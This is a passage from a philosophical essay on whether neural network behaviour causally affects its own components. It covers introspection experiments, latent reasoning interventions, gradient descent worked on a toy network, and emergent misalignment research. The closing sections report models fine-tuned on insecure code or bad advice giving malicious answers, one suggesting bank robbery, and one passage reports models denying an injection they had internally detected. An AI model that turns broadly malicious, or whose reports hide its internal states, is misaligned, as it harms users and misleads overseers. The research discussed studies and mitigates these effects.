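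Next the researchers injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations at the positions of the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same, but the model now said more often that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was greatest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1 it was strongest when they injected the vector slightly more than halfway through the layers.

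Two controls make the result more convincing. The researchers compared the matching vector with one for another, random word to check that the injection's content mattered, not just the disturbance. They also injected the matching vector after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the question about it, and found no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on activations from before the word appeared, which affected later positions through the direct arrows in the graph.

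Without an injection, a model's activations depend only on the text, including the activations that lead it to disown "bread". If the model had picked "bread" itself through a very unlikely random number, the text would be the same, so the model would be just as likely to call the word an accident. The activations can therefore reflect that "bread" was an improbable reply to that sentence, but not whether the model or someone else put it there.

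The direct arrows can carry information that never appears in the text. In *Latent Introspection*, models denied in writing that anyone had injected a concept into their earlier context. When the researchers decoded the activity of intermediate layers as if it were output, they found clear signs that the models had detected the injection, though these signs weakened in the final layers. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and false alarms by only 0.6 per cent.

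*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes the difference between the two routes in its definition of introspection. A model's report on its internal state does not count as introspection if the state influences the report through tokens the model has already written, since anyone else could have drawn the same conclusion by reading them. The two routes are equivalent for the question of downward causation, because in both, earlier events affect later events that are not part of them.

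### Feeding back activations instead of text

Some experimental models reason without generating intermediate text. In latent reasoning, the model uses a list of numbers from its hidden layers as the next input in place of a token. After several such steps, it writes an answer.

This is harder to analyse than ordinary generation for two reasons. The model produces no text between question and answer, so a user cannot type in the intermediate step and a transcript does not record everything that was fed back. And if the model does not sample at each step, researchers cannot use different random numbers to vary the intermediate step while keeping the earlier activity the same.

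A version of the substitution argument still applies, because a researcher can insert the list of numbers directly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each latent step as a variable in a causal model and intervenes on it. If hₜ is the list at step t, the researcher replaces it with h′, written do(hₜ = h′), and reruns the steps that follow. If h′ equals the list the model would have produced, nothing later will change.

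*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tried three kinds of intervention:

- **Removal.** The researchers deleted latent steps from a chosen point on. The more of the early steps they kept, the less often the answer changed.
- **Editing.** They turned the latent lists towards a target answer without changing their overall size, which changed the model's answer in 21.5 per cent of cases.
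- **Transplanting.** They moved the whole sequence from one problem into another, to see whether the answer would shift towards that of the first problem.

The edits are the weakest evidence about normal reasoning, because even a list of the usual size may be one the model would never produce.

In latent feedback, a latent step causes later activity in the ordinary way, because it comes before the activity it affects and does not overlap with it. This is true even though the step never leaves the model and is clearly part of its reasoning. Latent feedback therefore rules out one possible explanation of why ordinary generation is no problem for Craver and Bechtel, which is that the token leaves the model and comes back in, so that the cause is outside the mechanism, like the tap on the worm's head.

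### Two descriptions of the same graph

On the mediated-effect reading, earlier tokens and activations cause later activations, and all of these together make up the writing of the proof. On Krickel's reading, the first half of the writing causes what an attention head does in the second half, which is downward causation. Both readings include every arrow in the graph, so they predict the same result if a researcher swaps a token, blocks attention to a sentence or alters a cached activation.

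They do classify some cases differently. Suppose a model writes the first half of a proof in one run, and a user prefills the same words in another. The head's activity during the second half is identical in both runs. On Krickel's reading, the cause in the first run is an earlier stage of the model's writing, and the second run has no such stage, so only the first is a case of downward causation. She could reply that the model also processes prefilled text, and that this processing is an earlier stage of a broader behaviour, but then the cause is no longer that the model wrote the first half.

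A classification can coherently depend on history. Whether a banknote is genuine, for example, depends on who printed it, even if a forgery is perfect. But a researcher could not then determine from any measurement of the head, however detailed, whether the causation was interlevel. For Craver and Bechtel, the causal claim is the same in both runs, and only the claim about parts changes, because the user's words are not part of the model's writing.

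One advantage of Krickel's way of speaking is that it encourages people to describe causes at the level of the whole behaviour. If many wordings would have had the same effect, "the model switched to another method" may explain later activity better than a list of the tokens it generated in doing so. Woodward's test for this is whether the wording makes no further difference to later activity once the meaning is fixed.

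Bogdan and colleagues' measure of importance does not test whether a sentence's meaning or its exact wording affects what the model does next, because they exclude replacement sentences that are too close in meaning to the original. A researcher would need those excluded runs to answer the question. If the model continued in much the same way after a paraphrase of sentence 13, the right cause to cite would be the decision to convert the number, not the exact words. The decision would be a higher-level cause of the kind Craver and Bechtel already accept, acting on later activity.

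## Whether training lets a network's behaviour change its components

While a language model generates text, its output can change its later activations but not its weights. Training does change the weights, and it may give defenders of downward causation their best case in neural networks. During training, a formula called the loss scores the network's output, usually by how far it falls from a target. A procedure called an optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The loss doesn't score individual weights or attention heads, so the performance of the whole network seems to determine what happens to its smallest parts.

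Training, unlike a new prompt, can change how a network responds to the same text, and so can change what Baumgartner and Casini take to be the phenomenon.

### One step of gradient descent

A network with two weights is enough to show how this works. Let its output be y = w₂ · w₁ · x, with x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, so that y = 1. Suppose the target is 2 and the loss is L = ½(y − 2)², which is 0.5 at the start. The gradient consists of the rates at which the loss changes with each weight:

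∂L/∂w₁ = (y − 2) · w₂ · x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − 2) · w₁ · x = −1 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.5

Gradient descent multiplies each rate by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight. So w₁ rises to 0.7 and w₂ to 2.05. The output for the same input is now 1.435, and the loss has fallen to about 0.16.

By Woodward's standard, the output was a cause of these changes. A researcher could let the network compute its output of 1 and then overwrite it with 3 before the optimiser calculates the loss. The error, y − 2, would be 1 instead of −1, and the weights would move to 0.3 and 1.95. Everything else would be the same, so the difference in the weights must be due to the output.

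But the events happen one after another:

weights and input → output → loss → gradient → new weights → new output

The network outputs 1 before its weights change, and the change is not part of producing that output. The new behaviour, outputting 1.435 for an input of 1, cannot have changed the weights, because it occurs only after they have changed. The claim that learning to refuse harmful requests changed a model's attention heads is true if it means that the model's earlier responses led to the change, but false if it means that the new tendency to refuse did.

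Craver and Bechtel's translation treats the network as one part of a larger system that includes the loss calculation and the optimiser. The causal claim is that the network's output and the target determine the error, which the optimiser uses to change the weights. The constitutive claim is that these steps, repeated many times, make up the training of the network. Krickel could still call the early steps a downward cause of later changes in the weights, since the early steps are a stage of the training and the later changes are components in it.

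### Networks that behave alike and change differently

If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 0.5, the network still outputs whatever number it receives, but each weight gets the update the other had before. The table adds a third network in which both weights are 1.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Output | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.435 |
| 2, 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.435 |
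| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.21 |

Before the training step, the three networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. The same step then changes their weights by different amounts, and afterwards the third network's output differs from that of the other two. This violates Woodward's conditional irrelevance, which requires that lower-level detail make no further difference once we know the higher-level variable. The behaviour helps to cause the change in w₁, but the size of that change also depends on w₂.

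A defender of downward causation could pick a less specific effect, such as the output moving towards the target. The exact weights hardly matter to this effect. In any network that starts with an output of 1, the output rises by roughly 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²), which is always positive, although very large weights would make the network overshoot. "The output was too low" is therefore a good explanation of the improvement. But the improvement is a change in what the whole network does, so this explanation does not show the whole changing a part.

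### Scores with less detail

The loss in this example depends on how far the output was from the target. In reinforcement learning, the score may be a single number, the reward, for a whole answer. Suppose that the network answers yes with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w₂w₁x)),

which is about 0.73 for the original weights. It answers yes and receives a reward of 1. A standard method changes w₁ by step size × reward × (1 − p) × w₂ × x, or about 0.054, and w₂ by about 0.013. If the weights swap, so do the changes. The reward has little detail, but the optimiser combines it with detailed information about the inside of the network, so conditional irrelevance fails here too.

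Evolution strategies do without that internal information. The optimiser makes small random changes to the weights, scores each altered network, and moves the weights in the directions that scored well. For the original network, four alterations of 0.1 are enough to show the method:

| Altered weights (w₁, w₂) | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 2.1 | 1.26 | 0.274 |
| 0.6, 1.9 | 1.14 | 0.370 |
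| 0.4, 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.673 |
| 0.4, 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.769 |

The average loss is 0.322 with w₁ raised and 0.721 with it lowered. Dividing the difference by 0.2, the gap between the two values of w₁, gives a slope of about −2.0. The same calculation for w₂ gives about −0.5. The optimiser has found almost the same gradient we calculated before, and the new weights are again about 0.70 and 2.05.

This is the strongest version of the case from training. Given the alterations and their scores, the original weights make no further difference to the size of the update, so conditional irrelevance holds. The scores also belong to whole networks, but these are the four altered networks, not the one whose weights the optimiser updates. The original network's loss of 0.5 does not enter the calculation. Its behaviour does not determine the four scores either, because networks that behave alike can respond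 differently to the same alteration.

### Campbell's termites

Donald Campbell argued in 1974 that natural selection is a form of downward causation. His example, as Martínez and Moya (2011) reconstruct it in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, is the jaw of a worker termite or ant. The jaw is a lever, and its muscles attach where they can apply the greatest force at a certain distance from the joint. DNA determines which proteins make up the jaw, but Campbell thought we need the laws of levers to explain why the insect has that DNA, because insects with well-designed jaws were more successful. He concluded that the laws governing selection at a higher level "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances".

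As with training, the order of events matters. Jaws in one generation affect which DNA exists in later generations, but no insect's jaw changes its own DNA. Most workers do not reproduce, so their jaws affect later DNA only by helping relatives that do. Martínez and Moya defend the term "downward causation", but they say a single step shows only upward causation, from DNA to bodies. In their view, downward causation appears over a sequence of at least two generations and is a series of causal events of the same type, not a separate kind of causation. Craver and Bechtel could accept all of this except the term "downward causation".

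Other writers have complained about the name too. Menno Hulswit argued that most discussions of downward causation are really about explanation or determination, according to El-Hani and Queiroz (2005) in *Downward Determination*. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson had earlier used the phrase "reconstitutive downward causation" himself, but in *Downward Causation* (2011) he agrees that "causation" is misleading there. The complaint is fair about the laws of levers, which explain why some jaws bite harder but are not events that cause anything. Biting does affect which DNA survives, though, so the complaint is less fair in that case.

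Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, objects that the mechanists' denial of causation between levels leaves no room for real relations between them. He also thinks that philosophers have overlooked detailed theories of such relations in ecology and evolutionary biology. In his view, levels of organisation involve integration, emergence and control as well as composition. But mechanists can deny that a whole causes changes in its own parts and still accept control, since one part of an organism can regulate another.

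### What selection explains

A more serious objection to Campbell comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can, which depends on how she learnt. Similarly, Sober argues, selection explains why a trait is common in a population, but mutation and inheritance explain why an individual has it. If he is right, selection changes how common certain DNA is without explaining why any one termite has it.

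Karen Neander replies that selection is cumulative. Martínez and Moya adapt her illustration, in which someone spins a box containing eight numbered balls and eight holes with matching numbers. Suppose for simplicity that each ball has an independent one-in-eight chance of landing in its own hole on each spin. All eight will do so on the same spin only about once in 17 million spins. But if each ball stays in place once it lands in its hole, filling all eight takes about 21 spins on average. Similarly, once selection has made a useful gene common, there are more copies that could mutate into something better. Selection therefore affects which variants arise later as well as which survive. This answers Sober's claim that selection only filters, but the influence still runs from earlier organisms to the DNA of later ones.

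A successful group may come to contain more parts of a certain kind even if selection has not acted on the group. Okasha (2012), in *Emergence, Hierarchy, and Top-Down Causation in Evolutionary Biology*, discusses an example from the biologist George Williams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast deer leaves three offspring and a slow one leaves one, whichever herd they live in. A herd with eight fast deer and two slow ones leaves 26 offspring, and a herd with two fast and eight slow leaves 14. The faster herd leaves more offspring only because each fast deer leaves more than each slow one. Okasha calls such a link between a group's traits and its success a cross-level by-product.

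He also considers an argument, similar to Kim's, that all selection on groups is like this. A herd's traits and its success both depend on the traits of its members, so any causal link between the two must really hold between facts about the members. Okasha replies that biologists want to know whether selection among the members explains the group's success, not whether some lower-level process does. Showing that every higher-level process has lower-level causes doesn't answer that question.

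His reply also helps with training. We can always describe an update weight by weight, but we cannot say how well a single weight did on its own. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 improves the output when w₂ is 2. If w₂ were −2, the same change would move the output from −1 to −1.4, further from the target. So we need to refer to the whole network's performance to explain why a change in one weight was an improvement. Craver and Bechtel can accept this, since it concerns what explains the change and does not add another cause.

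### How far training resembles selection

In both training and selection, how well a whole performs affects which parts exist later, or what state they are in. Both processes are cumulative. For example, a second training step in the two-weight network would start from weights of 0.7 and 2.05 and raise the output from 1.435 to about 1.70.

Gradient descent differs from selection because it works on a single network and calculates which change to each weight would reduce the loss. Selection requires several variants, some of which leave more copies than others, and the mutations that produce them do not occur because they would be useful. In Sober's classroom example, gradient descent resembles teaching a child to read, while picking the best of several trained networks resembles admitting only children who can already read. Evolution strategies fall between the two, because they test random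 variants but then adjust one set of weights instead of letting the best variants reproduce.

Sober's objection to Campbell does not apply to training, because training does explain why a particular network has the weights it has. Training is also a better example than Campbell's termites of a whole affecting its own parts. It changes the weights of the same network that produced the output, whereas a termite's DNA stays the same regardless of how well its jaws work.

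The optimiser, however, is not part of the network. In *Demystifying Downward Causation in Biology*, Haddad distinguishes strong composition, in which the upper level consists of the lower one, from weak composition, in which the supposed upper-level cause surrounds the system from outside. As an example of weak composition, she describes *Pheidole* ants, which probably evolved an additional caste because the available food changed. Biologists often call such influences downward causation, though Haddad grants that they do not meet the philosophers' strict definition. The optimiser affects a weight much as food affects an ant. Even if the network's boundary were extended to include the optimiser, this would be one part acting on another rather than a whole acting on its parts.

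### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes describes the difference between prompting and training better than the idea of levels does. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) defines a triggering cause as one that comes before its effect and regularly leads to it, and a structuring cause as what makes the triggering cause have that effect.

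A prompt is the triggering cause of activity in a model's attention heads, and training is the structuring cause of how the heads respond to it. Suppose the two-weight network receives an input of 1 after its first training step. The input triggers an output of 1.435, and the training step explains why the output is 1.435 and not 1. A structuring cause thus explains a relation between input and output. A top-down experiment that varies only the prompt changes triggering causes and holds the structuring ones fixed.

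Dretske drew the distinction to show that what an animal represents can help explain its behaviour even though biological events trigger that behaviour. Something similar might be true of a network. If training strengthened a feature's effect on the output because the feature was active when code contained a security flaw, then what the feature indicated in the past helps explain what it does now.

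### Which weights change

Both weights in the small network change at every step, but many weights in large models may not. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) examined ten models and seven reinforcement learning methods, and found that training changed as little as 5 per cent of the weights. With one method, PRIME, about 20 per cent of the weights changed consistently, another 8 per cent received changes that cancelled out, and about 70 per cent never changed.

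*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning left between 70 and 95 per cent of the weights unchanged, within a small numerical tolerance, while supervised fine-tuning left only 5 to 15 per cent. So training on a score for the whole network does not necessarily change every weight.

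These percentages don't show which weights the new behaviour depends on. A weight may be essential even if it stays the same, like part C in the three-part network from the discussion of prompts, and it may change without affecting the behaviour a researcher is studying.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The most detailed recent evidence about changes in components comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to misbehave much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

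In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes of this misalignment inside the model. They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they had 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then tested the models on 44 prompts meant to bring out misbehaviour. Models trained on wrong answers often made harmful or illegal suggestions. For instance, one trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct answers did not make such suggestions.

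The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activity in the model's middle layer before and after training. They picked 1,000 features whose average activity on the 44 prompts had increased, then steered the original model with each one. Ten of these were especially strong at producing misaligned answers. The strongest, which the team call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its vector to the original model's activations produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misalignment.

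This combines a top-down comparison with a bottom-up test, but the top-down half varies the model's training, not its prompt. If the model reads the same text before and after training, any difference in its activity must come from changed weights, though the comparison does not show which ones. The steering results are also limited evidence of the feature's normal role. The team used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less, which may have pushed the activity beyond its normal range.

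The team also varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent were bad, although the models' misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature therefore changed before the tests could detect any broad misbehaviour, so it would be wrong to say that the misbehaviour activated it.

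In supervised fine-tuning, a model's weights can change without the model misbehaving, because the loss depends on the probability it assigns to the wrong answers in the data, whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning is a better case of behaviour affecting components, because the model is rewarded for answers it produces itself. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and these models also became misaligned. The team point out that a single reward carries much less information than a full set of wrong answers, and suggest that broad misalignment may be "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. On this view, pre-training on human text gives a model a variety of personas, and training on wrong answers strengthens the ones that make such answers more likely.

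Retraining the model that had learnt from insecure code also shows that different changes can produce similar behaviour. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Retraining on secure code seems to have reversed more of the original change, while retraining on health advice seems mainly to have suppressed its wider effects.

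### Testing which changes matter

A feature may become more active simply because a model has read thousands of questions about health. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares each misaligned model with one trained on harmless data about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone should cancel out. For each subject, it selects the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. This comparison is better, but it cannot show which changes contributed to the misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes measuring such changes throughout training, again with harmless controls, and then intervening on them.

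*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments in which Drake and Eberstadt intervened during low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts changes in the weights to a small number of directions. When they removed a persona direction from the model's activations throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent. Removing a random direction left it at 4.4 per cent. The model still learnt the narrow coding skill, so the persona direction contributed to the spread of the misbehaviour but was not necessary for the skill.

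The training method also affects which components change. In a model with 32 billion parameters, low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code shifted activity towards the persona direction, but full fine-tuning from the same weights on the same data did not. But removing the direction during full fine-tuning of a model of that size cut misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. It seems a direction can affect what a model learns even when training does not shift the model's activity along it.

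*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports the seemingly paradoxical result that pushing a model's activity away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent, whereas pushing it in a random direction lowered it. The weights may have changed to compensate for the push, as they can in the two-weight network. If a researcher subtracts 1 from that network's output during the first training step, the error doubles to −2 and the weights move to 0.9 and 2.1. Once the researcher stops subtracting, the output is 1.89, compared with 1.435 after ordinary training. When a direction is removed altogether, changes to the weights cannot restore activity along it, which could explain why removal reduced misalignment and pushing increased it.
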